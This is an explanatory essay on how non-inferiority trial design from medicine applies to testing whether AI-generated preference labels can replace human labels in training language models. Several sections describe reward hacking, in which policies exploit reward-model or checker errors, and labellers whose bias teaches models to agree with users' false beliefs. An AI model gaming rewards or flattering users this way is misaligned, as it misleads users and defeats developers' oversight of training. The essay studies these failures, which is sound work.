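# What evidence would show that AI feedback is non-inferior to human feedback for alignment

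## Human feedback, AI feedback and the logic of a non-inferiority trial

Preference training comes late in the making of a language model, when the model can already write fluent text. Developers teach it which answers to favour by using judgements about which of two outputs is better. These judgements are called human feedback when people make them and AI feedback when another model does, usually by following written instructions or principles. Human judgements are expensive to collect at scale, so developers increasingly use cheaper AI judgements, and they often report that the result is just as good.

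In medicine, a non-inferiority trial tests whether a substitute is worse than the standard treatment by less than a margin that the investigators fix in advance. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, give the example of a new treatment to prevent tuberculosis. Investigators might accept slightly less protection in return for a simpler dosing schedule or fewer side effects. Here, human feedback is the standard treatment, AI feedback is the substitute, and the advantage of the substitute is its low cost.

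### From two answers to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers written by people, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The resulting model is the SFT baseline. This training is limited because good examples take a long time to write, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single right answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

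Their running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of human judgements. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers only "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and suggests checking a current source. The user picks the second answer. That choice is a preference label, and the person or model that makes it is the labeller.

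Developers collect many such labels and use them to train a reward model. They usually take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and add one that outputs a single number: a score r for an answer to a given prompt. To connect scores with labels they use the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a formula for paired comparisons that goes back to the 1950s:

P(answer A beats answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

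Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labeller's actual labels as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. A reward model can therefore rank answers to a prompt, but it has no absolute scale of quality.

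The last step trains the policy, the model whose behaviour finally matters. It starts as a copy of the SFT baseline, writes answers to prompts, and shifts towards the kinds of answer that the reward model scores highly. Without a brake the policy can wander into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and the policy maximises

average reward − τ × (divergence from the SFT baseline)

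where the divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence, in full) is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, aims for the same optimal policy without a reward model. Because the objective includes the penalty, the best policy has a known mathematical form, which can be rearranged to give the reward of an answer. That reward equals a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the baseline, plus a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula removes the reward scores and leaves an objective that contains only the labels, the baseline and the policy. Training on this objective raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected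 ones.

AI feedback replaces a person's probability of preferring answer A with an AI labeller's. The formula, the penalty and the optimisation stay the same. In Constitutional AI, an influential early method from 2022, a model first criticises and revises its own answers against a list of written principles, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. The model then produces pairs of answers, an AI evaluator picks the better one in each pair, and these choices replace human labels. Liu and colleagues note that many systems still keep some human supervision as an anchor.

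### Three claims that sound like one

A developer who writes that AI feedback is as good as human feedback may mean that the AI labeller and people choose the same answer when they see the same pair. The developer may instead mean that a reward model trained on AI labels predicts new human judgements as accurately as one trained on human labels. Or the developer may mean that the policies, which are the only models users interact with, behave equally well whichever labels were used to train them.

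A high rate of agreement with human labels does not guarantee an equally good reward model. Two AI labellers could each agree with people on 80% of pairs, and so score the same in an agreement study, but make different kinds of mistakes. If one makes its mistakes at random, it still prefers the better answer in most comparisons, and with enough labels a reward model can recover the human ranking. If the other is wrong only when the worse answer is much longer, and always wrong then, its reward model learns to reward length.

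An accurate reward model does not guarantee a good policy either. Developers measure its accuracy on the sort of answers that the preference dataset contains, but training drives the policy towards whatever scores highest, which may include kinds of answer that the dataset hardly covered. If the reward model overrates some of those answers, training tends to make the policy produce them. This is usually called reward hacking, and Liu and colleagues list the symptoms: answers that are repetitive, too long or stylistically overdone, which score well but which people dislike. They conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough to guarantee good alignment downstream. Two reward models with the same accuracy can misjudge different kinds of answer, and so produce different policies. DPO has no separate reward model to test, so the argument has to link the labels directly to the policy's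 behaviour.

Low agreement between AI and human labellers doesn't show that AI feedback trains worse policies. Human labellers get tired and contradict each other, so an AI labeller that departs from them might train a better policy. Since high agreement doesn't establish non-inferiority either, researchers have to train the policies and compare how they behave.

### Superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority

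Two regulators have written guidance on such comparisons for medicines, and their reasoning carries over to AI training. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (November 2016) is final but non-binding. The newest European text, the European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (24 October 2025), is a draft that would replace two guidelines from 2000 and 2005. Public consultation closed on 31 May 2026. The EMA's status page, *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*, still listed it as a draft in August 2026, and no announcement of its adoption has surfaced since.

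C is the average outcome under the active control, the established treatment (human feedback), and T is the average outcome under the test treatment (AI feedback). Higher numbers are better, so C − T is the loss from switching. Each design starts from a null hypothesis, the statement the trial is designed to reject, and uses a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated trials, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value.

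| Design | Null hypothesis | To reject it, the 95% interval for C − T must |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority of AI feedback | C − T ≥ 0: AI feedback is no better | lie wholly below 0 |
| Equivalence | C − T ≤ −M or C − T ≥ M: the two differ by M or more | lie wholly between −M and M |
| Non-inferiority | C − T ≥ M: AI feedback is worse by M or more | have its upper end below M |

The EMA subtracts in the opposite order, T − C, and asks that the interval lie above −Δ. The two tests are equivalent, and under either convention a substitute that is worse by the full margin has a 2.5% chance of being declared non-inferior.

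Non-inferiority is the right design for testing AI feedback, because a substitute much better than the standard would fail an equivalence trial. Regulators use equivalence trials for copies of existing drugs, where a difference in either direction is a bad sign. Better policies from AI feedback would not be a problem, so the only end of the confidence interval that matters is the one that shows how much worse AI feedback could be.

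The control, C, also needs to be defined precisely. The FDA wants an active control with a well-defined effect, but human feedback is less uniform than a tablet because labellers differ in expertise, attention and values. A trial against hurried crowd workers has a different control from a trial against trained specialists, so success in one is only weak evidence of success in the other.

### Three intervals and one margin

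In a hypothetical trial, the outcome is a policy's win rate against the SFT baseline, meaning the share of comparisons in which evaluators prefer the policy's answer. A policy that learned nothing from feedback would win 50%. The human-feedback policy wins 70%, so human feedback adds 20 percentage points. The investigators set the margin M at 5 points.

Suppose they run 1,800 comparisons for each policy and the AI-feedback policy also wins 70%. The estimated loss is 0 and the interval for C − T runs from −3 to 3. Its upper end is below 5, so the trial shows non-inferiority.

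If there had been only 250 comparisons for each policy and the result had still been a tie, the interval would run from −8 to 8. The trial would be inconclusive, because the data could not rule out a loss of 8 points, which is two fifths of what human feedback added.

Now suppose they run 7,400 comparisons for each policy, and the AI-feedback policy wins 67%. The interval for its shortfall runs from 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points. The upper end is below the 5-point margin, so AI feedback is non-inferior, but the lower end is above 0, so it is also measurably worse. The FDA includes this case in its chart of possible results, and Schumi and Wittes remark that the opposite of "non-inferior" is "not non-inferior" rather than "inferior". The FDA cautions that a successful non-inferiority trial will only rarely justify calling two drugs equivalent or similar.

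(These intervals allow only for chance in the comparisons. Training the same model twice on the same kind of labels can give two different policies, and a real trial would have to widen its intervals to allow for that.)

The trial of 1,800 comparisons would have failed on the same data if the margin M had been 2 points instead of 5, so the margin has to be set before the results are known. The EMA strongly discourages changing it afterwards, because the sponsor could hardly convince anyone that the results had not prompted the change.

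### Why "no significant difference" shows so little

The most common argument for a substitute is that a study found no statistically significant difference between it and the standard. This means that the study failed to reject the hypothesis of no difference, which can happen because the difference is tiny or because the study was too small to detect it.

Suppose that, in 100 comparisons for each policy, the AI-feedback policy wins 58% and the human-feedback policy wins 70%. The AI-feedback policy has lost 12 of the 20 points that human feedback gained over 50%. The interval for the loss runs from about −1 to 25 points, and because it includes zero, the difference is "not significant". A developer could report that in good faith even though the method had apparently lost more than half the benefit of human feedback.

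Significance tests and non-inferiority tests can lead to opposite conclusions. In the example with 250 comparisons, a significance test finds no difference, but the trial ruled out very little. In the example with 7,400, it finds AI feedback significantly worse, but the loss is smaller than the investigators had agreed to tolerate. A non-inferiority trial takes an unacceptable loss as its null hypothesis. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims non-inferiority, so a lack of evidence counts against the claim.

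Drug companies still confuse a non-significant result with the absence of an effect, despite having statisticians on staff and decades of guidance. European regulators' statisticians complained about this in submissions when they met EFSPI, a federation of industry statisticians, in May 2026, according to the meeting's minutes (EFSPI, 2026).

### Why careless measurement helps the substitute

Errors that obscure the difference between two treatments push the measured difference towards zero. This makes superiority harder to show but non-inferiority easier, and Schumi and Wittes observe that careless investigators tend to benefit in non-inferiority trials.

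Suppose the true win rates are 70% with human feedback and 64% with AI feedback, a loss of 6 points against a margin of 5. With 5,000 careful comparisons for each policy, the interval for the loss would run from about 4.2 to 7.8 points, and the trial would not show non-inferiority. If the evaluators lose interest and guess on half of the pairs, and their guesses split evenly, the win rates fall to 60% and 57%. The measured loss is then 3 points, with an interval from about 1.1 to 4.9, so AI feedback would pass as non-inferior. A larger sample would not correct this error, because it would narrow the interval around 3 points instead of 6.

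The same guessing can make a superiority trial fail. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 80 comparisons, that human feedback beats the SFT baseline. With attentive evaluators, the win rate is 70% and the interval runs from 60% to 80%, well above 50%. If the evaluators guess half the time, the win rate falls to 60% and the interval runs from 49% to 71%. That interval includes 50%, so the trial doesn't show that human feedback is better.

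Bored evaluators can hide a real difference between policies, and so can prompts so easy that every policy answers them well. Mixing up the treatments has the same effect. Schumi and Wittes imagine a trial with randomisation so botched that half the patients in each group take the new drug and half take the old, so the groups look alike even if one drug is better. The same problem would arise here if some human labellers pasted the two answers into a chatbot and copied its choice. The human-feedback arm would then consist partly of AI feedback, which would make the two arms look more alike than they would with real human labels.

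### What a two-way comparison has to assume

In the guessing example, the evaluators also cut the measured advantage of human feedback over the baseline from 20 points to 10, so the 5-point margin went from a quarter of that advantage to half of it. Several of the regulators' terms address this problem.

M1 is the whole effect that the active control is assumed to have over no treatment. It is the largest margin allowed, because a substitute that loses all of M1 has no effect. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that the investigators judge acceptable, and it cannot exceed M1. In the example, M1 is 20 points and M2 is 5, though real investigators would have to estimate M1 cautiously from past trials. Ruling out a loss of M1 shows only that AI feedback is better than no preference training, which the EMA calls absolute efficacy. A developer who says AI feedback is "as good as human feedback"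 is claiming relative efficacy, which requires M2 as the margin.

Assay sensitivity is the ability of a trial to detect a difference of a specified size if one exists. The guessing evaluators removed much of it, and a trial with only two arms cannot reveal the guessing, because similar win rates can occur whether both kinds of feedback worked, neither did, or no evaluator was paying attention.

Without an untreated group, investigators rely on the constancy assumption, that the active control works as well in the new trial as it did in past ones. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors. Researchers established their effect on deaths from heart failure before beta blockers and spironolactone became standard treatment, so it is unknown whether the effect persists when patients also take those drugs. The problem is worse for human feedback, because the SFT baselines of 2022 were far weaker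 than today's and may have had more to gain from it.

The EMA regards a three-arm trial, which compares the substitute, the standard and a placebo, as the scientifically ideal design. Medical researchers can rarely run one because it means withholding an effective treatment from sick people. Model developers don't face this obstacle. Their SFT baseline, which gets no preference training, already provides a no-feedback arm equivalent to the placebo. They can also add a degraded-feedback arm, a policy trained on labels deliberately corrupted by a known amount, to test whether the evaluation can detect the difference.

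Biocreep is the loss of effect over a series of substitutions, each judged non-inferior to the one before. If drug B is judged non-inferior to drug A, and drug C to drug B, C may still be no better than placebo if the margins were generous. Similarly, if human feedback adds 20 points and the margin is 5, four successive substitutions that each lose just under 5 points would remove nearly all of that benefit, even though each could pass its trial.

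## Agreement studies: whether AI labels match human labels

Comparing labels is the easiest way to test AI feedback because it doesn't require training a policy. Researchers have a model label items that people have already labelled, then count how often the labels match.

The share of items on which a model matches human labels is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose a model matches the majority of human annotators (people who label data) on 72% of items. It is a poor replacement for a typical annotator who matches the majority of the others on 95%, but slightly better than one who matches them on 70%. Three recent procedures therefore use the annotators' agreement with one another as the baseline.

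### Holding out one annotator at a time

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, January 2025) proposed the alt-test, which requires at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items, but no known correct labels. The researcher sets one annotator aside and checks, for each item, whether the model's label or that annotator's label is closer to those of the remaining annotators. For categorical labels, closeness is the share of remaining annotators who gave the same label. A tie counts in favour of both.

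Suppose that, over 100 items, the model is closer on 18, the annotator is closer on 12, and they tie on 70. The model is then at least as good as the annotator on 88% of items, and the annotator at least as good as the model on 82%. The null hypothesis is

ρ(model) ≤ ρ(annotator) − ε

where the two ρ's are these percentages and ε is a margin that reflects the money and effort a model saves. With ε at 10 points, a paired t-test rejects the null easily (p is about 0.002). If the scores were the other way round, the model would be behind by 6 points. That is inside the margin, but 100 items are too few to rule out a shortfall of 10, so the model would fail against this annotator.

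The researcher repeats the comparison for every annotator and corrects for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, which means two out of three in the smallest permitted panel. Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold where the stakes are high. They tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets, and at least one model passed with some prompt on nine of them.

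Jiaman He and colleagues proposed the Statistical Turing Test later in 2025. The researcher first measures agreement among all the human annotators, then replaces all of one annotator's labels with the model's and recomputes the agreement. The researcher repeats the replacement for each of the other annotators and averages the results. The model passes if this average is within a margin above or below the all-human agreement. The margin is based on how much agreement differs between two groups of people.

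This makes it an equivalence test, which has the same drawback here as in other trials of AI feedback. A model can fail because it follows the annotators' shared judgement more reliably than a tired annotator does, and so raises the panel's agreement. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *ALTRA-TEST* and prefer a non-inferiority test. They keep an equivalence version for studies of disagreement itself, where a model does harm if it makes people look more unanimous than they are.

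### Swapping one label in a panel

Omar and colleagues also point out that the alt-test and the Statistical Turing Test both need the same annotators to label every item. Preference data seldom meet this requirement. Usually a large pool of people each judge a few pairs, and many datasets don't record who judged which. Of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected, 11 did not meet it.

Their AltRA-Test, published in November 2026, needs only several human labels per item, and anyone can provide them. It uses a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to estimate how much a result would vary from study to study. Each round draws as many items as the dataset holds, with replacement, so some items repeat and others are left out. For each item, the procedure draws a panel of k human labels, normally three, then makes a second version of the panel in which the model's label replaces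 a randomly chosen human label.

The next step is to measure agreement in both versions. Omar and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha, a standard coefficient that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If R_h is the agreement of the all-human panels and R_m that of the mixed panels, the substitution gap is

Δ = R_m − R_h

A positive gap means that the labels agree more with the model in the panel than without it. A negative gap is a loss, and the largest acceptable loss is the margin

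ε = c (k_c / k)(1 − R_h)

Here 1 − R_h is the disagreement among people, and c is the proportional increase in disagreement that the researcher will accept. The fraction k_c / k adjusts for panel size, where k_c is the size for which the researcher chose c. The swapped label belongs to two of the three pairs of labels in a panel of three, but to only 9 of the 45 pairs in a panel of ten. One bad label therefore lowers agreement less in the larger panel, and the margin shrinks in the same proportion.

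The model passes if the 5th percentile of Δ + ε across the rounds is above zero, which means roughly that Δ + ε is above zero in at least 95% of them. With k = k_c and the default c of 0.1, if human agreement is 0.80, disagreement is 0.20 and the allowed loss is 0.02, so agreement in the mixed panels may fall to 0.78. If human agreement is 0.50, the allowed loss is 0.05, so agreement in the mixed panels may fall to 0.45.

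Omar and colleagues chose 0.1 by simulation. They generated items with known true labels, added errors at controlled rates, and checked how often the test made the right decision. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the simulated models that were more accurate than the simulated people, and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it still accepted 88% of the more accurate models.

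They then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. Few of the models accept every kind of input, so there were only 201 combinations of model and dataset. Under the default prompt, which tells the model to reason before it answers, 71 of the 201 passed (35%). When each model used whichever of up to five prompting techniques suited it best, 95 passed (47%).

The second figure may be too high because a model counts as passing if any of its prompts passes. Five independent tries at a 5% error rate would give an unsuitable model a 23% chance of at least one false pass. These tries share the same items and model, so the true chance is probably lower, but a developer who picks a prompt this way should confirm it on fresh items. The best single technique, a majority vote over several prompts, passed in 83 cases.

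Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every text model passed on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets. On one of those four, which concerns loneliness, agreement among people was 0.90, but agreement in the mixed panel was at most 0.61 with any model. The most successful model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed with at least one prompt on 16 of 20 datasets.

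Of the 71 passes, 49 were comfortable, with agreement rising when the model joined the panel. One dataset, CIFAR-10H, also allowed a check against the truth, because the correct categories of its small photographs are known. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works for tasks that have a right answer and annotators who usually find it.

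### A margin that widens as people agree less

Preference labels are a harder case because people often disagree about which answer is better. The AltRA-Test's margin is proportional to this disagreement, so it is widest where the human labels carry the least information.

Omar and colleagues defend this by arguing that some disagreement is natural in subjective tasks, where a panel's agreement also varies more. They accept that a useless model could pass if people hardly agreed. In their simulations, a model that labelled at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but sometimes passed below that. They therefore recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and want researchers to report that agreement alongside the result. They think that if a model passes when human agreement is near zero, using it will change little, because the human labels contained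 little signal.

The 0.2 floor does exclude random labels. Whether it excludes a model that has kept only part of the human signal is a matter of arithmetic. In a mixed panel of three, one pair of labels is still human with human and the other two are human with model. If the model uses each label about as often as people do, then

R_m ≈ (1/3) R_h + (2/3) A

where A is the agreement between the model and a single person. A loss of ε in the panel therefore corresponds to a shortfall of 1.5ε in the model's own agreement with people.

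| Human agreement, R_h | Loss allowed in the panel, ε | Model's agreement with people at the margin, A | A as a share of R_h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.020 | 0.770 | 96% |
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.425 | 85% |
| 0.28 | 0.072 | 0.172 | 61% |
| 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 40% |

At the recommended floor, a model that agrees with people only half as well as they agree with one another would fall within the margin and pass, given enough items. In a drug trial, M2 is normally a share of the effect that the investigators want to preserve. Here the margin is a share of the disagreement, so the part of the signal at risk grows from 4% to 60% down the table. The reply from Omar and colleagues answers only the extreme version of the objection. A researcher can fix the remaining problem by choosing a smaller c for subjective tasks, but this requires more items.

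Only the lower rows matter for preference training. The 0.28 row is MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between model answers. Most of the other preference datasets in the study, which cover generated images, video and speech, fall below the 0.2 floor.

The AltRA-Test also replaces only one label in three, while a developer who adopts AI feedback may replace all of them. Three people who make different mistakes can outvote one another, but three copies of one model's label all contain the same mistake. A panel with only one model label cannot show how much worse this makes the labels. The test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the annotators either, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge.

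A model can pass on a whole pool of annotators and still fail for some groups within it. DICES-350, a dataset of judgements about the safety of chatbot conversations, records its annotators' age, education, gender and race. Four models passed the test on the whole pool. When Omar and colleagues ran it separately in each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. A developer who chose one of those three from the pooled result alone would be training on labels that represent Latinx annotators worse than other groups.

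### Choosing between research proposals

Some of the judgements that developers would most like to hand over to AI are much harder than labelling restaurant reviews. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested one of them: deciding which of two proposals for AI safety research is better.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, four researchers to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

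Before discussion, the preferences implied by one researcher's scores matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Among judgements that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68%. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs where a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time. Often no single other researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs that could be checked directly, agreement was 83%.

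The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs. The others scored as low as about 41%, and nearly all were within the range that guessing would produce. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The benchmark is therefore too imprecise to rank the models reliably or show whether Fable 5 trails the researchers by 5 points or by 30, though it gives good reason to think that the model is behind. General ability predicted the scores poorly. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general benchmarks for AI agents but scored near chance on these pairs.

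Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on that. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, compared with 9 expected by chance. Leaving the question out of the prompt raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of the two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

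A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. The objection has some force for both the human standard and the models. With two options, 53% agreement is about 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, well below the minimum that Omar and colleagues recommend. Hurried researchers' unfiltered preferences would make a very weak active control, because a model could match them without knowing anything about research. Baig and colleagues could detect a model falling short only by using the filtered labels.

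### Why the kind of error matters

Even if an AI labeller does well in an agreement study, matching reliable human labels on 75% of pairs, what a reward model learns from the AI's labels depends on how the other 25% are distributed.

Take the simplest case first. Let p be the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B. The AI labeller makes the same choice as the person, except that it flips the label with probability e, whatever the answers contain. It then picks A either when the person picks A and no flip occurs, or when the person picks B and a flip does:

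(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

Subtracting one half from this gives (1 − 2e)(p − ½). The flips pull every preference towards 50%, but as long as e is below one half, the answer most people prefer still wins more often. With e at 0.25, an answer that 80% of people prefer wins 65% of the time, and with e at 0.4 it wins 56%. When e is one half, each answer wins half the time, and above that the labels favour the answer fewer people prefer.

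A developer can largely make up for a weaker signal by collecting more labels. For close comparisons, the number needed grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction of labels flipped. That is four times as many labels at a flip rate of 0.25 and 25 times as many at 0.4. AI labels may be cheap enough to make this worthwhile. Flipped labels also shrink the reward gap between responses. At a flip rate of 0.25, an 80% preference appears as 65%, which reduces the gap in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model from 1.39 to 0.62. If the penalty for leaving the SFT baseline stays the same, the policy will move less, so the developer may have to lower the penalty too.

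Systematic errors depend on what the prompt or the answers contain. They change the AI labeller's probability from p to p + b, where the bias b is large for some kinds of pair and zero for others. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of p + b more precise but doesn't reduce b.

Imagine two labellers that each judge 10,000 pairs of answers, with one correct and one wrong answer in each pair. In 2,500 of the prompts, the user states a false belief, and the wrong answer agrees with it. The first labeller makes random mistakes on a quarter of all pairs. The second makes mistakes only when the user states a false belief, and then it always prefers the answer that agrees with the user.

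| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, no false belief (7,500 pairs) | 5,625 | 7,500 |
| Correct labels, false belief (2,500 pairs) | 1,875 | 0 |
| Correct labels in total | 7,500 | 7,500 |

Two labellers can both score 75% in an agreement study and still produce different reward models. If the first prefers the correct answer three times out of four on every kind of prompt, a reward model trained on enough of its labels will learn to favour correct answers throughout. The second labeller is wrong only on the quarter of prompts where the user is mistaken, and there it always prefers the answer that agrees with the user. Its reward model will learn to favour agreeing with users' mistakes. Collecting a million pairs instead of 10,000 would not correct this, because the reward model would see 250,000 examples of the same error instead of 2,500.

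The problem would be even worse if false beliefs were rare. If they appeared in only 2% of prompts, the second labeller would match the correct labels 98% of the time and look far better than the first in any study that averages over prompts, as all three replacement tests do. Researchers can run a test separately on prompts with false beliefs, much as Omar and colleagues did with groups of annotators, but this only works for errors that somebody has thought to look for.

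Experiments on a related kind of training support the distinction. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of models trained on rewards from automatic checkers, which decide, for instance, whether a maths answer is right or a program runs. They conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but they also lowered final accuracy when the training budget was fixed or a penalty kept the policy near its starting point.

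Errors that a policy could learn to trigger did far more damage. In one controlled arithmetic task, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A similar error for answers that opened with "Certainly" left accuracy stuck at 64.3%. The size of the drop depended on how much reward the trigger earned and how often the policy already produced it.

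These checkers mark single answers as right or wrong, so the numbers don't carry over to preference labels, though the mechanism, a form of reward hacking, plausibly does. If training rewards an error that affects 1% of the pairs in an agreement study, that error can later affect most of the policy's output.

Systematic disagreement can also come from errors in the human labels. If hurried annotators reward confident answers without checking them, an AI labeller that does check will systematically disagree with them, and a developer can't tell from the agreement rate alone whose labels are better.

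### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

A developer who distrusts AI labels can correct them without paying people to label everything. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use a small set of human labels to estimate the AI labeller's bias, then subtract it during training.

Their main method modifies the loss that DPO minimises, a measure of how badly the policy fits the labels. The developer has AI labels for all the pairs and human labels for a sample of them. The corrected loss is

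loss on AI labels, all pairs − (loss on AI labels, sample − loss on human labels, sample)

The part in brackets estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss. If the human-labelled answers come from a different model than the rest, the method also reweights them to make the two sets comparable.

In the example of the labeller that always sides with mistaken users, a random sample of 2,000 of its 10,000 pairs would include about 500 with a false belief. The human and AI labels would differ on exactly those pairs, and the subtraction would cancel the bias towards agreement from the other 2,000 wrong labels. Adding the human labels to the dataset would not do this, because the AI labels would still outnumber them four to one. However, the correction depends on the error appearing in the sample, and if only one prompt in a thousand contained a false belief, the 2,000 human labels would include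 only about two examples.

An agreement study can help a developer decide how many human labels to buy, though it can't show that none are needed. Xia and colleagues derive an error bound in which the uncertainty from the human sample is proportional to √(ν/n), where n is the number of human labels and ν is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree. If they disagree 25% of the time, that term is as small with 2,000 human labels as it would be with 8,000 human labels and no AI labels.

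Xia and colleagues tested the method on existing preference datasets. They corrupted the labels to imitate a poor AI labeller, then restored the original labels for 20% of the pairs. The table shows each policy's win rate against the datasets' reference answers, and what share of the gain from fully correct labels each approach kept.

| Task and source of label errors | SFT baseline | Simple mixture | Corrected | All labels correct | Gain kept: mixture | Gain kept: corrected |
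|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 40% random flips | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 53% | 95% |
| Dialogue, 40% random flips | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 47% | 96% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak model | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 68% | 87% |

Random flips don't reverse any of the underlying preferences, so the impressive results in the first two rows are weak evidence of how well the method removes a bias. A second method, which avoids the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, did less well in a separate experiment on summaries. It kept 57% of the gain, compared with 40% for a simple mixture.

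The third row is closer to the real problem because the errors came from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and presumably had some pattern. The correction recovered less of the gain in this case. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, stood in for the human labellers and also judged the final policies, so the experiment shows that a few labels from a strong model can correct many from a weak one. It does not test whether human labels would correct the biases of a strong AI labeller, which is the problem developers face.

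## Head-to-head training experiments

The direct way to compare human and AI feedback is to train two policies that differ only in who labelled their preference data. Few researchers have done this. The best-known attempt is *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback vs. from human feedback), in which Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) trained policies for three tasks. They first released their results in 2023, and Liu and colleagues still cited them in April 2026 as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback.

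### Two policies from one baseline

Lee and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, to give helpful answers in conversation, and to give harmless ones. All the models started from PaLM 2 XS, an extra-small version of a 2023 Google model. The human-feedback arm used human labels from public datasets, which covered about 92,000 pairs of summaries and more than 40,000 pairs of answers for each kind of dialogue. In the AI-feedback arm, a much larger model, PaLM 2 L, judged the same pairs.

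For summaries and helpfulness, Lee and colleagues prompted the AI labeller to reason about both answers before choosing. They then recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as its next word, so each label was a pair of numbers such as 0.6 and 0.4. On 18% of pairs of summaries, PaLM 2 L chose the same position after the summaries swapped places, nearly always the first. To reduce this bias, the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

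They trained one reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a policy by reinforcement learning, with the usual penalty for diverging from the SFT baseline. Raters ranked the policies' summaries and their answers on the helpfulness task from best to worst. For harmlessness, raters marked each answer as harmful or harmless, because many answers were equally safe. Three people rated each of about 2,000 instances, each with one prompt and several policies' answers.

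| Win rate | Summaries | Summaries, corrected for length | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against SFT baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback against SFT baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Raters judged 88% of the AI-feedback policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the SFT baseline. Lee and colleagues concluded that AI feedback is a viable alternative to human feedback. They estimated that an AI label costs about $0.06 and a human label $0.67.

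Lee and colleagues set no non-inferiority margin in advance, so their evidence that AI feedback matches human feedback on summaries and helpfulness is a non-significant difference. This evidence is stronger than most of its kind because they included the SFT baseline, and both policies clearly beat it on summaries, which shows that the raters could detect a gain of about 20 points there. It is less certain that they could have detected a 5-point loss. The 2,000 instances cover every comparison in the paper, so each win rate is based on fewer. If the summary comparison used 500 prompts, the tie would be uncertain by up to 4 points either way, before allowing for chance differences between training runs.

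Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences. They left it out of the main results because neither kind of feedback meaningfully improved on the SFT baseline after they corrected for length. The two could easily have tied in a direct comparison there as well, but only because neither had worked.

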